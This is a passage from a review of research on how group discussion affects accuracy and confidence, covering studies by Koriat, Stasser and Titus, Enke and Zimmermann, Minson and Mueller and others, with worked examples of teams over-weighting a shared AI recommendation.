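Koriat found that discussion strengthened mistakes that most people make rather than correcting them. Pairs did better than individuals on the ordinary line drawings and worse on the misleading ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed (57.7% alone and 57.2% together). Confidence rose on both kinds of drawing. When pairs settled on a wrong answer to a misleading drawing, their confidence in it was 80%, compared with 72% when they had answered alone.

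A second experiment used true-or-false questions about geography. One misleading statement was that Lima, in Peru, is west of Miami. Lima is further east, but many people think the statement is true because they picture South America directly below North America. The members of forty new pairs answered all the questions alone, then together, then alone again.

| | Ordinary questions | Misleading questions |
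|---|---|---|
| Correct, alone before discussion | 79.5% | 34.1% |
| Correct, together | 88.8% | 21.1% |
| Correct, alone after discussion | 83.0% | 25.7% |
| Confidence, alone before discussion | 86.7% | 79.7% |
| Confidence, alone after discussion | 90.0% | 84.5% |

On the ordinary questions, people's private accuracy rose by 3.6 points and their confidence by 3.3, so the extra confidence was about right. On the misleading questions, accuracy fell by 8.4 points and confidence rose by 4.8. The students could not have told from their own confidence which kind of question they were facing. Koriat had no comparison group that answered three times without a partner, so repetition could explain some of the change, though in his earlier experiments repeated answering had changed accuracy very little.

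His explanation resembles the persuasive-arguments account, with a shared pool of clues in place of arguments. Each person thinks of a few clues, picks the answer that most of them support, and is more confident the more the clues agree. Confidence therefore rises with an answer's popularity, and it rises with correctness only because popular answers are usually correct. If most of the clues in the pool point to the wrong answer, two people who compare theirs will usually find more support for that answer.

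Deference to the more confident partner also contributes. When two students disagreed, they adopted the more confident one's answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 65% in the second. Koriat calculated that if pairs had always done this, they would have been right on 31% of the misleading items, slightly below the 34% for individuals. The real pairs did even worse, about as badly as the weaker member of each pair (28%). Discussion seems to have hurt accuracy more than simple deference would have.

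Koriat deliberately filled a large part of his tests with misleading items, which are fairly rare in most subjects. A group answering a random set of questions should usually gain from talking, but discussion can do harm on the occasional question that most people get wrong for the same reason.

### Overconfidence spreads between peers

Confidence can also pass between people who have no answer to agree on. Cheng, Anderson and Tenney (2021), in *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, studied overplacement, the exaggerated belief that one ranks above others. Koriat measured a different kind of overconfidence, being too sure of a particular answer.

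In six studies, Cheng and colleagues found that people who worked together in randomly assigned pairs converged on similar levels of overconfidence about their own rank. Observing an overconfident peer made people more overconfident, even days later and on different tasks, but only when the peer belonged to their own group. People who had caught this overconfidence passed it on to third parties, and participants did not report being aware of the effect. The opposite result was also plausible, since people often respond to assertive behaviour by becoming more submissive.

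In the experiment closest to AI advice, Paese and Kinnaly (1993) had people take a knowledge test and rate how sure they were of each answer. Participants then saw a fictitious peer's answers and certainty ratings, and retook the test with those answers in view. Paese and Kinnaly varied the peer's accuracy and certainty separately. People who saw a confident but inaccurate peer became more overconfident. Cheng and colleagues object that participants were copying the peer's answers, so their ratings may reflect trust in the peer rather than in themselves.

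This is a flaw for their purposes, but it comes close to the situation of a team with an AI recommendation, because a printed list of answers with stated certainties looks much like the output of a system that reports a confidence score. It suggests that readers can adopt a source's unjustified certainty before any discussion begins. A machine might not have the same effect as a supposed peer, especially if overconfidence passes only between members of the same group.

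### When one member can prove the answer

Trouche, Sander and Mercier's *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* tested whether groups simply follow their most confident member. It used problems with a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that anyone can check. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5, because a $1.05 bat and a 5-cent ball add up to $1.10.

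In their first experiment, 42 students in Paris solved three such problems and then read an argument that an earlier participant had given, for either the right or the wrong answer. Students who had been wrong and read an argument for the right answer switched 45% of the time. No student who had been right switched after reading an argument for the wrong answer. The arguments were printed and contained no phrases such as "it's obvious", so students could not have switched because the arguer sounded confident.

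Later experiments measured confidence directly, and people who had been very sure of their first answer switched about as often as people who had doubted theirs. In group discussions among both adults and ten-year-olds, a member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when another member was more confident. Many of those who were convinced then solved new problems of the same kind alone, so they had understood the argument.

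Other research on provable problems is less encouraging. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) gave pairs easy mathematical questions. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that person's answer, but so did seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that people who alone had the right answer but were unsure of it tended to keep quiet. Trouche and colleagues suggest that some people in such studies had guessed the right option from a list and so could not explain it. They also acknowledge that they chose problems on which arguments were most likely to persuade people. Their results show that people can recognize a good argument and ignore how sure the speaker sounds, but not how often they do so on less clear-cut questions.

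### Whether pairs are better calibrated than individuals

Allwood and colleagues studied calibration in 60 pairs of students, using 80 general knowledge questions with two possible answers each. Twenty of the pairs went through three stages. First, the members answered alone and rated their confidence. Then they discussed each question and agreed on an answer, but still rated their confidence separately. Finally, with the answers fixed, they agreed on joint confidence ratings.

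| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60.2% | 70.3% | 10.1 points |
| Joint answer, separate confidence | 67.1% | 75.5% | 8.4 points |
| Joint answer, joint confidence | 67.1% | 77.9% | 10.8 points |

Discussing the questions raised accuracy by almost seven points, above what the better member of each pair had achieved alone, which is evidence that people learn something from each other. Confidence rose by about five points, so overconfidence fell, but the drop was not statistically significant. Then the pairs discussed only how sure they should be, and overconfidence returned to its starting level. Their joint confidence was 77.9%, close to the 78.3% average for the more confident member of each pair.

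The other 40 pairs skipped some of the solo work and ended up no better or worse calibrated. But earlier experiments by the same researchers found that pairs were less overconfident than individuals. Allwood and Granhag (1996) found this when students answered questions alone and then in pairs, and Allwood, Granhag and Johansson (2003) found it for questions about a short film. Pairs whose members had first answered alone were also better calibrated than pairs who had worked together from the start. Control studies showed that rating the same answers twice without a partner made no difference.

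Allwood and colleagues think the results were better because members arrived with their own answers and settled their confidence together while the answer was still open, so the less certain partner could hold back the more certain one. This is plausible, but they worked it out afterwards by comparing experiments, and nobody varied the two features independently. The 1996 recordings also support it. Pairs were badly calibrated when they treated one member as the expert, or when one member only gave an argument for the answer they had chosen, which is close to what Heath and Gonzalez mean by building a rationale.

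Pairs in the 60-pair experiment also estimated how many of the 80 questions they had got right, and these estimates were much closer to the truth. The 20 pairs in the table estimated 70.3% and scored 67.1%, though their confidence ratings for single answers were nearly 11 points too high. A team may therefore judge its overall record fairly well while being too sure of each decision.

Discussion did not inflate confidence in Meyen and colleagues' coin experiment, but the conditions favoured accurate confidence. Earlier research had found that people working alone were well calibrated on the task, and the researchers rewarded groups for accurate confidence figures. Members also had a lot to gain from sharing evidence. In one scenario, the three students' separate evidence justified 87%, 70% and 62% confidence that the coin was fair, and their combined evidence justified 96%. Even so, the groups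 weighted members' votes more equally than they should have.

### When the answer is a number

Groups often have to estimate a quantity, such as how many of a supplier's next hundred deliveries will be late. In *Wise teamwork*, Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) studied 969 discussions among 211 teams and found mixed effects on accuracy. The best predictor of these effects was what they call collective confidence calibration. Discussion tended to help when the more accurate members had been more confident beforehand, which makes sense if teams listen to whoever sounds surest.

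Suppose the three managers guess 6, 12 and 18 late deliveries, and the true number is 10. Their average guess is 12. If the manager who guessed 6 is the most confident, the others may move toward her and end near 10. If the manager who guessed 18 is the most confident, they may all end at 14, which is further from the truth than their original average.

Even in that second case, the typical manager has improved. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, explain this with an identity that holds for any set of guesses:

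average member's error = error of the group's average + variance of the guesses,

where every error is squared. Before the discussion, the managers' squared errors are 16, 4 and 64, which average 28. The group's average of 12 has a squared error of 4, and the variance is 24. After they all settle on 14, the variance is zero and every squared error is 16. The group's average has got worse, from 4 to 16, while the average member has improved from 28 to 16. If the managers agree completely, the average member ends up worse off only when the error of the group's average grows by more than the variance they started with.

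Pilgrim and Becker checked this against six published datasets, in which people saw each other's guesses, chatted by text or talked face to face. Guesses became more alike in 90% of the 2,236 trials, and individuals usually became more accurate, including in many cases where the group's average got worse. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes a live-audience experiment in which deliberation improved the averages too. The average of the answers agreed on by four groups of five was closer to the truth than the average of 1,400 people answering alone.

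These results are encouraging about accuracy, but they don't settle the question about confidence, because agreement both improves the average member's guess and makes people surer. Three managers whose estimates began 12 deliveries apart and who now all say 14 may well feel that they have found the right number, even though the average of their original estimates was twice as close.

### When confidence outruns accuracy

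Discussion is most likely to raise confidence beyond accuracy when members can't check the answer during the meeting. One person who sees why the ball costs 5 cents can show the others. Koriat's students could see the lines but had no agreed way to settle which was longer, and the people predicting sports results had to wait for the match. Many AI recommendations include both claims that members can check and claims that they can't. A manager with the delivery records can show the others whether the supplier missed four deliveries in March, as their AI system reported. If the system also predicts missed deliveries next year, the managers can judge that prediction only by each other's reasons and certainty.

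A shared error is another danger, because people then overestimate what their agreement shows. Suppose the AI forecasts 18 late deliveries and the managers, after seeing that number, guess 17, 18 and 19. The true number is still 10. The average member's squared error is 64.7, and 64 of that is the error of the group's average. Complete agreement would remove only the remaining 0.7, compared with 12 in the example without the AI. The managers would appear to agree but could learn almost nothing from each other. This inference from the arithmetic assumes that people stay close to the AI's number. A plausible but wrong recommendation could likewise turn an ordinary yes-or-no question into one of Koriat's misleading ones.

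The experiments also give some reason to collect private judgments before people talk, though the 60 pairs studied by Allwood and colleagues were no better calibrated for it. Private answers preserve disagreement that might otherwise never surface. In these experiments, only a partner could influence the students, so answering before the conversation was enough. Members of a team with an AI would also have to answer before reading its recommendation.

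## 1985 to 2019: Groups give too much weight to what every member already knows

The persuasive-arguments account assumes that people who discuss a question tell each other what they know, but people spend much of a meeting on facts that everyone already knew. For a team that has just read the same AI output, those facts include the AI's recommendation and its reasons.

### Hidden profiles

Psychologists call a decision a hidden profile when the best option looks mediocre to each member and stands out only once they combine what they know. Stasser and Titus (1985) created one in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Students at Miami University in Ohio chose among three invented candidates for student body president, each described by sixteen facts. Candidate A had eight attractive facts, four unattractive and four neutral, while B and C each had four attractive, four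 unattractive and eight neutral. Other students had rated the facts beforehand, so A was the best candidate by students' own standards, though no later event could prove the choice right.

The students read the descriptions, privately named a favourite, discussed the candidates in groups of four, agreed on one, and privately named a favourite again. The experiment had three conditions:

- Every member read all the facts.
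- Each member read only two of A's eight attractive facts but all four of his unattractive ones. For B it was the other way round, with all four attractive facts and one unattractive one. Between them, the four members still had everything.
- As in the second condition, A looked bad to everyone, but two members read descriptions that favoured B and two read descriptions that favoured C, so that the group would start out divided.

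In the second and third conditions, if each member had mentioned two facts about A, all four would have known his eight attractive points. The instructions warned students that other members might have information they lacked.

| | Everyone read everything | Facts divided, favouring B | Facts divided, favouring B or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred A before discussion | 67% | 25% | 21% |
| Preferred A after discussion | 85% | 20% | 17% |
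| Groups that chose A | 83% | 24% | 12% |

Only seven of the 38 groups with divided facts chose A, and each of those seven happened to start with at least two members who preferred him. Stasser and Titus had expected the groups split between B and C to do better, because disagreement should prompt people to share their evidence. They found no sign of this.

In the second condition, private support for B rose from 61% to 75%. Among the students who had all the information, support shifted toward A by a similar amount. Both shifts are polarization, and their size does not show that one set of groups moved further toward the wrong choice.

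Stasser and Titus proposed that two biases determine what group members mention. Members bring up facts that support the candidate they already prefer. The group is also more likely to mention a fact that several members know, even if no one is prejudiced. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all four members has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one.

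The students' memories fit this explanation. Where the facts were divided, students recalled more of the winner's attractive points after the discussion, though most had already read them. They did not recall noticeably more of his unattractive points, which other members could have told them. However, recall is only an indirect measure of what people said, and another result suggests that the discussion may not have mattered much. In 31 of the groups, at least three members began with the same favourite, and 30 of these groups chose that person, so a vote before the discussion would have produced nearly the same choices.

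### The common-knowledge effect

Shared information can dominate a decision even if nobody mentions it. In *The Common Knowledge Effect*, Gigone and Hastie (1993) had groups of three read short descriptions of students and estimate their course grades, first individually and then by consensus. A piece of information influenced the group's estimate more when all three members had read it than when only one had. But the number of members who had read it had no further effect once Gigone and Hastie controlled for the members' individual estimates.

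So the shared information had its effect before the discussion started. For example, suppose three managers each expect 10 of a supplier's next 100 deliveries to be late. All three then read that the supplier's main warehouse has flooded, which adds 6 to each estimate. One of them also knows that the supplier has hired extra drivers, which takes 6 off hers. Their estimates are now 16, 16 and 10, which average 14. If all three had known both facts, they would all have said 10. The flood affects the average three times as much as the extra drivers do, although each manager weighed the evidence sensibly.

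Gigone and Hastie's groups were no more accurate than the average of their members, and the members were unaware of the effect. If the same thing happens with an AI recommendation, a chair who tells people to set it aside and discuss the case on its merits would achieve little, because the recommendation would already have shaped everyone's opinion.

Discussion mattered more in another experiment. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Every member had half of the information, and the researchers divided the other half among them so that the right answer was not obvious to anyone. The groups talked more about the shared half, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Both findings may be right, since people's first opinions could settle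 most decisions while the few groups that do discuss the unshared facts choose better. Groups can also split the difference more easily when agreeing on a grade than when choosing between two professors.

### Credulous Bayesians

A group that averages its members' opinions gives shared information too much weight, but it doesn't become more confident. Confidence rises when people also treat their agreement as further evidence. In *Extremism and Social Learning* (2007), Glaeser and Sunstein model when this is reasonable.

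In the model, people estimate an unknown quantity, such as the right damages in a trial. With no evidence, their best guess is 0. Each person then gets one signal, which is the true value plus some random error. The model describes how reliable the starting guess and the signals are by their precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. If the starting guess has precision *P*₀ and each signal has precision *P*₁, a person whose signal is *S* should estimate

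*P*₁*S* / (*P*₀ + *P*₁).

This is always closer to 0 than the signal itself, because a person with one unreliable signal has reason to be cautious. If *n* people pool signals whose errors are independent, they should all estimate

*P*₁ × (sum of the signals) / (*P*₀ + *nP*₁).

In Glaeser and Sunstein's example, *P*₀ is 4, *P*₁ is 1, and three people have signals of 0, 1 and 2. Their individual estimates are 0, 0.2 and 0.4. When they pool their signals, they estimate 3/7, or about 0.43, which is more extreme than any of their individual estimates. They have polarized without making a mistake, as the managers did when they pooled nine different reasons.

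The answer changes if the errors have a common cause. Let *v* be the share of the error variance that is common to everyone, for instance because they all read the same newspaper. The correct estimate is then

*P*₁ × (sum of the signals) / ((1 + (*n* − 1)*v*)*P*₀ + *nP*₁).

If half the error variance is common to the same three signals, the group should arrive at 3/11, or 0.27. That is still more extreme than its average of 0.2, but not more extreme than its boldest member. Glaeser and Sunstein call people credulous Bayesians if they update by the right kind of rule but underestimate how much of the error is common. In the extreme case, credulous Bayesians treat all the error as independent and again arrive at 0.43.

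Glaeser and Sunstein prove that more credulity makes beliefs more extreme and less accurate, and widens the gap between people's real and perceived error. They also show that bigger groups do worse if credulity and common error are both large enough. The table applies their formulas to the example, assuming complete credulity and that half the error variance is common. Each figure is a variance, so lower is better.

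| People in the group | Error with correct pooling | Error with credulous pooling | Error the credulous group believes it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.182 | 0.204 | 0.143 |
| 5 | 0.176 | 0.235 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.172 | 0.301 | 0.071 |

Someone with no evidence who always guesses 0 has an error variance of 0.25. Ten credulous people do worse, and believe their error is less than a quarter of its real size.

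These theorems describe hypothetical people, and some of the evidence that real people are this credulous is only loosely related to the claim. Glaeser and Sunstein cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which participants judged which of three lines matched another in length after several of Asch's accomplices had given the same wrong answer. About 70% went along with the accomplices at least once. This shows that people give way to a unanimous group, but not that they treat opinions from one source as independent.

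### Correlation neglect in the laboratory

Economists call that miscounting correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for it with participants who knew exactly where every number came from. The participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, guessed how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for closer guesses. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally reliable estimate.

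One group of participants saw all four estimates. In one task these were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best guess is their average, 7.75. The other group saw A's estimate and three reports, each of which averaged A's estimate with one of the others, so in the same task they saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. The original estimates can be recovered from these numbers. For example, if A's estimate is 12 and the average of A's and B's is 10.5, then B's is 9. A participant who instead averages the four numbers gets 9.88, which gives A's estimate 62.5% of the weight instead of the correct 25%.

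The median guess was 8 among people who saw the separate estimates and 9.1 among those who saw the blended ones. The two groups' guesses differed significantly in nine of ten tasks, and each time the blended group gave too much weight to A. Enke and Zimmermann scored each person's neglect from 0 (fully corrects for the overlap) to 1 (ignores it). The median was 0.68 with blended messages and 0.05 with separate ones. But most people who saw blended messages corrected either almost completely or hardly at all.

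The error made participants' guesses too extreme, but not too high or too low on average. They guessed too high when A was too high and too low when A was too low. In the task above, the container held 10 items, so the people who neglected the overlap happened to guess closer to the true number. Across the experiment, however, they earned about €2.70 less, or nearly half of what a typical participant earned for accuracy.

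Enke and Zimmermann then looked for the cause. Laziness seems unlikely, because tripling the payments made people spend longer on the tasks but didn't change the bias. The arithmetic wasn't too hard either. The bias disappeared in a simpler version with two computers and one report, although people could do perfectly there by copying the report, which was itself the best guess. The bias returned when there were still two computers but three overlapping reports. It shrank when the same participants worked on both separate and blended messages and were told to watch which was which. A hint to think about how the reports came about had a similar effect. People can correct for the overlap, but many don't notice that they need to.

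Team meetings have much the same structure. The AI's output is A, and each of three managers gives a report that blends the AI's view with something only that manager knows. The instructions told participants in the experiment that each blend was half and half, but a manager who hears that a colleague is fairly sure usually doesn't know how much of that confidence comes from the AI.

The experiment studied individuals reading numbers, without conversation, so it is not direct evidence of how groups talk. The bias does seem to extend to more natural material, since participants who read real newspaper reports of overlapping forecasts for the German economy also showed signs of it. Other experiments in which people learn from one another often fit the pattern, but Enke and Zimmermann list three that fit it less well.

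### Counting the AI three times

The odds rule for independent judges shows how much harm this could do in a team with an AI. No one has run the following case as an experiment. It is a calculation from assumed accuracies, and it needs several assumptions:

- The question has a yes-or-no answer, and the two are equally likely before anyone sees any evidence.
- The AI is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true.
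- Each of three members also has private evidence, such as a phone call or a site visit, which points to the right answer 60% of the time.
- The AI's errors and the members' errors are independent. In particular, the AI has not already used the members' evidence.
- Each member knows these rates and weighs the AI against their own evidence correctly.

Suppose the AI recommends yes, but each of the three members has evidence for no. The AI's recommendation gives odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33, in favour of yes. Each member's own evidence multiplies those odds by 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, so each member alone has odds of 1.56 and leans yes, with a probability of 61%.

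Pooled correctly, the AI counts once and each member's evidence counts once:

2.33 × 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.69,

which is a 41% chance of yes. The group should say no. If the members instead treat their three opinions as independent, they multiply 1.56 by itself three times and get odds of 3.76, or 79% for yes. They have counted the AI three times. Each of them has a reason to doubt it, and their agreement makes them surer that it is right.

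Now suppose all the members' evidence supports yes. Each member alone is 78% sure, and pooling the evidence correctly makes the group 89% sure. Counting the AI three times makes it 98% sure. The group answers yes either way, but when it overcounts the AI, it expects to be wrong in one such case in fifty and will be wrong in about one in nine.

The table adds the mixed cases and shows how often each would occur in a thousand cases where the AI says yes.

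| Members whose own evidence supports the AI | Cases per 1,000 | Chance the AI is right | Group's confidence if it counts the AI three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 170 | 89% | 98% |
| 2 | 389 | 78% | 95% |
| 1 | 331 | 61% | 89% |
| 0 | 110 | 41% | 79% |

A group that counts the AI three times follows it in every row, so it is right 70% of the time, as often as the AI. Before the discussion, the members gave the same answers with an average confidence of 70%, so they were perfectly calibrated. The discussion raised their average confidence to 92%.

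A group that pools correctly would overrule the AI in the 110 cases in the bottom row and be right 72% of the time overall. The gain is only two points because three pieces of contrary evidence rarely occur together. At these accuracies, double counting distorts confidence far more than it harms decisions. In a larger team it would also lead to more wrong decisions. If five members all have evidence for no, the correct probability of yes falls to 24%, while the credulous group's estimate rises to 90%.

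The members could avoid the error without seeing each other's evidence. The AI alone justifies 70%, so a colleague who has seen its recommendation and says 61% must know something against it. Three members who each say "yes, 61%" therefore have three pieces of evidence for "no" between them. They can multiply their odds and divide twice by the AI's odds, which removes the two extra copies of the AI's recommendation and leaves odds of 3.76 / 2.33² = 0.69. This is the same step as recovering B's estimate from the average of A and B.

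The result depends on the assumptions. If the three members all got their evidence from one warehouse clerk, it should count only once, and yes with 61% confidence would be correct. If the AI had already taken the clerk's report into account, even 61% would be too low. If members lean on the AI so heavily that they ignore what they know, they will all say 70%, and nobody could tell from their opinions that they had reasons for doubt.

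Real groups probably don't multiply odds in full, which would take three members at 61% to 79%. If they gained only the eight points that Koriat's agreeing pairs did, they would say 69%. The correct figure is 41%, so they would still be 28 points too high and on the wrong side of 50%. Even a group that averaged its members' opinions, and so stayed at 61%, would say yes.

Pilgrim and Becker reach a related conclusion about numerical estimates. In their model, a group usually does better when accurate people have more influence, but it can give its most accurate member too much, because the average of everyone's estimates may still be more accurate. A group could also give too much weight to an AI that is more accurate than each of its members. In the example, the AI is 70% accurate and each member is 60% accurate, yet all three members together should outweigh it.

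### Boulder and Colorado Springs

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) provides evidence that people polarize even when they share most of their information. The study brought together 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. People met in groups from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the Boulder residents had become more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs residents more conservative.

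Members of each group also came to agree with one another more. In a later article on the experiment, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) report that members' anonymous opinions also became more extreme and more alike, which suggests that they were not only saying what their neighbours wanted to hear.

Glaeser and Sunstein interpret this as an example of credulous Bayesians. People in each city had lived with the same influences for years, the public had already debated affirmative action and same-sex unions at length, and few participants could add anything on the technical question of climate change. If people became more extreme without learning much, they were presumably treating each other's opinions as new evidence.

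That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't single it out. People would have moved the same way if they wanted to keep up with their neighbours, or if they talked themselves into a firmer view while explaining it. The questions were also about policy, so no one can say whether either city became less accurate. The experiment is still good evidence that like-minded people polarize on familiar topics.

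### Deliberative polls

Discussion can have quite different results under other conditions. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers recruit a random sample of the public, including people on all sides. Participants read briefing materials that present the competing arguments, talk in small groups with trained moderators and question experts. They then fill in a private questionnaire and do not have to reach agreement.

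Fishkin reports that such discussions often bring opponents closer together. In an example from Colorado Politics (2026), the share of Republican participants who supported forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many had worried about crime and unpaid taxes, and the discussions covered evidence that these immigrants pay some taxes and have low crime rates. The change was much larger than those in the classic polarization experiments, and it was in the opposite direction from the Republicans' initial leaning.

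This striking result covers only one question, though, and "depolarization" here means that the parties moved closer, which can happen alongside group polarization. Suppose a room is half Republicans and half Democrats, and 10% of the Democrats support the policy throughout. Support in the whole room would fall from 45% to 25%. The room would go from leaning slightly against the policy to being firmly against it, so it would polarize even as the parties converged.

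Deliberative polls also differ from the Colorado groups in several ways, so comparing them can't show whether the moderators, the balanced materials or the mix of people made the difference. The mix may explain much of it, since the two sides moved much closer together in the earlier experiments with evenly divided groups of undergraduates.

A meeting about one AI output resembles both settings. As in a deliberative poll, everyone has read the same document, so a shared source can't be the whole problem. But the poll's briefing gives people the best arguments against their own side, while a recommendation picks an answer and usually lists reasons for it. An AI output that set out the case for and against, with no verdict, would be closer to the briefing. The meeting is more like the Boulder groups in that people who might have disagreed are likely to lean the same way once they have read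 the recommendation. Members also usually have to agree on a decision, and few teams have a neutral moderator to ask quiet members what they know.

On balance, an ordinary meeting of this kind looks more like the Boulder discussions than a deliberative poll. This judgment is based on the conditions, since none of these studies involved an AI. A purchasing manager and a warehouse manager probably have more separate evidence about a supplier than neighbours have about climate change, which favours the team. But the students in the candidate experiment also had separate evidence, and most of their groups never used it.

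## 2012 to 2019: Groups take less advice from outsiders

Research on advice has found that when a group has settled on an answer and an outsider then offers a different one, the group moves toward it less than a person working alone would. Groups may therefore resist an AI recommendation, although their tendency to discuss what every member already knows suggests they would follow one they had all read.

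### How researchers measure the use of advice

In the usual experiment, a person estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the adviser that the person covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose one of the three managers expects 12 of a supplier's next hundred deliveries to be late. An AI system forecasts 18, and she changes her estimate to 14. Her estimate was 6 below the AI's forecast and moved 2 toward it, so her weight of advice is 2/6, or 0.33. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 12, 0.5 if she had moved to 15 and 1 if she had adopted the AI's forecast of 18.

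Weight of advice can't be calculated if the AI's number matches her first estimate of 12, because the formula divides by zero, even though she may trust the AI completely. If the AI says 13 and she moves to 14, her weight of advice is 2. Researchers usually reset values above 1 to 1 and negative values to 0, and some leave out cases where the advice was close to the first estimate. Averages can also mislead, since an average of 0.33 could come from a manager who always moves a third of the way to the AI's number, or from one who adopts it every third time and otherwise ignores it.

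If the judge and the adviser are equally good and make independent errors, giving the advice a weight of 0.5 produces the most accurate result on average, but people usually give it less. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 129 datasets and 17,296 people, found that people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. According to Yaniv (2012), people lose more accuracy this way when several advisers are available, because they give the other opinions about the same total weight however many there are.

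People working alone seem to treat a machine's advice much like a person's. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants revising their forecasts gave an average weight of 0.41 to a personal AI's advice and 0.44 to a human expert's. This is only one experiment, and its figures depend on how the weight is estimated. The personal AI's weight was 0.55 when the researchers fitted a single weight to all rounds, which gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast.

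### Pairs take less advice than individuals

Minson and Mueller (2012), in *The Cost of Collaboration*, asked whether working with a partner changes how people use advice. They had 252 people estimate nine quantities about the United States, such as the percentage of households that own pets. Some worked alone, and others talked with a partner and gave a joint estimate. Everyone then saw the estimates of another individual or pair and could revise their own. According to the Association for Psychological Science, participants started each of the two rounds with a $30 bonus and lost a dollar for every percentage point of error.

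Minson and Mueller found that pairs were more confident than individuals and gave advice less weight (19.5% against 32.3%). The pairs' first estimates were marginally more accurate, but the difference disappeared after revision. When one pair advised another, the combined judgment of four people was no better than that of two or three. Pairs were no better than individuals at telling whether their own estimate or the adviser's was closer to the truth. The researchers calculated that pairs' final estimates would have been significantly more accurate if the pairs had used advice as much as individuals did.

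A little arithmetic shows how a small lead can vanish. Let the average squared error of one person's estimate be 1, and suppose that judge and adviser make independent errors. A judge whose own squared error is *s*, and who gives one adviser a weight of *w*, ends with an error of

(1 − *w*)² × *s* + *w*².

For someone working alone, *s* is 1 and *w* is 0.323, which gives 0.56. A pair that starts 10% better, with *s* at 0.9, but gives the advice a weight of only 0.195 ends at 0.62, about 10% worse than the individual. To stay ahead, it would need to start at least 19% better. The real pairs finished level with individuals, perhaps because people make similar mistakes on questions like these, so advice helps everybody less than the formula assumes.

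### How much advice a pair should take

Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt objected in 2013 that pairs ought to take less advice, and they restate the argument in *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do* (2019). A pair's joint estimate already combines two opinions, so an adviser adds a third. If two managers agree on 12 late deliveries and an equally competent outsider says 18, they should average the three opinions and settle on 14, which gives the advice a weight of one third. A manager working alone should settle on 15, which gives it a weight of one half. A pair should therefore give advice two thirds of the weight an individual should, and the pairs' 19.5% is not far from two thirds of the individuals' 32.3%. On this view, everyone in the experiment took too little advice, but the pairs were no more stubborn than the individuals.

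Minson and Mueller (2013) replied that a pair's estimate doesn't contain two independent opinions. Their pairs had started talking before either member committed to a number, as people often do at work. If each pair had really combined two separate opinions, it should have done as well as the plain average of two people who had never met. It didn't. The pairs' average error was 40.4 percentage points, compared with 34.4 for the average of two separate individuals. (Schultze and colleagues later recorded errors of only about 16 points on German versions of the same questions, so the two teams may not have calculated error in the same way.)

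Minson and Mueller also calculated the weights that would have brought people closest to the truth. The table shows these beside the weights that come from counting every person's opinion equally.

| Who judged | Who advised | Actual weight of advice | Correct weight if every person counts equally | Correct weight from the measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | One person | 31.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
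| One person | A pair | 33.2% | 66.7% | 47.1% |
| A pair | One person | 19.1% | 33.3% | 52.9% |
| A pair | A pair | 19.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Pairs gave advice 30 to 34 points too little weight, and individuals 14 to 18 points too little, when the right weight is based on the measured errors. When the right weight is instead based on counting every person equally, pairs and individuals fell short by similar amounts, and the small difference was not statistically significant.

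Minson and Mueller have the stronger argument about their own experiment, because they checked how accurate the pairs' estimates were instead of assuming it. But their conclusion depends on how the pairs worked, since a joint estimate might have deserved more weight if each member had formed an opinion beforehand.

The table also shows that people gave almost the same weight to advice from one person as to advice from two. Pairs acted as though two people judged better than one when deciding how much to trust themselves, but not when weighing advice. Other research has found that people do take the number of advisers into account, so this result may not hold generally.

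### The 2019 replications

Schultze and colleagues then ran three studies with 303 pairs and 194 individuals. They expected pairs to take less advice than individuals, whether or not the pairs' first estimates justified this, because people believe that two people judge better than one and don't notice when both have been thinking the same thing.

In the first study, 299 students answered nine of the original questions in German and six new ones whose answers had no upper limit, such as the population of a city. On three of the new questions, people overestimate about as often as they underestimate, so two people's errors can cancel out. On the other three, nearly everyone errs in the same direction. The table gives errors in percentage points for the original questions and as a percentage of the true value for the new ones.

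| | Original questions | New questions, errors in both directions | New questions, errors in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, alone | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Weight of advice, pairs | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Confidence (1 to 5), alone | 2.70 | 2.32 | 2.25 |
| Confidence (1 to 5), pairs | 2.98 | 2.87 | 2.50 |
| Error of first estimate, alone | 15.83 | 55.80% | 282.31% |
| Error of first estimate, pairs | 15.81 | 31.83% | 190.66% |

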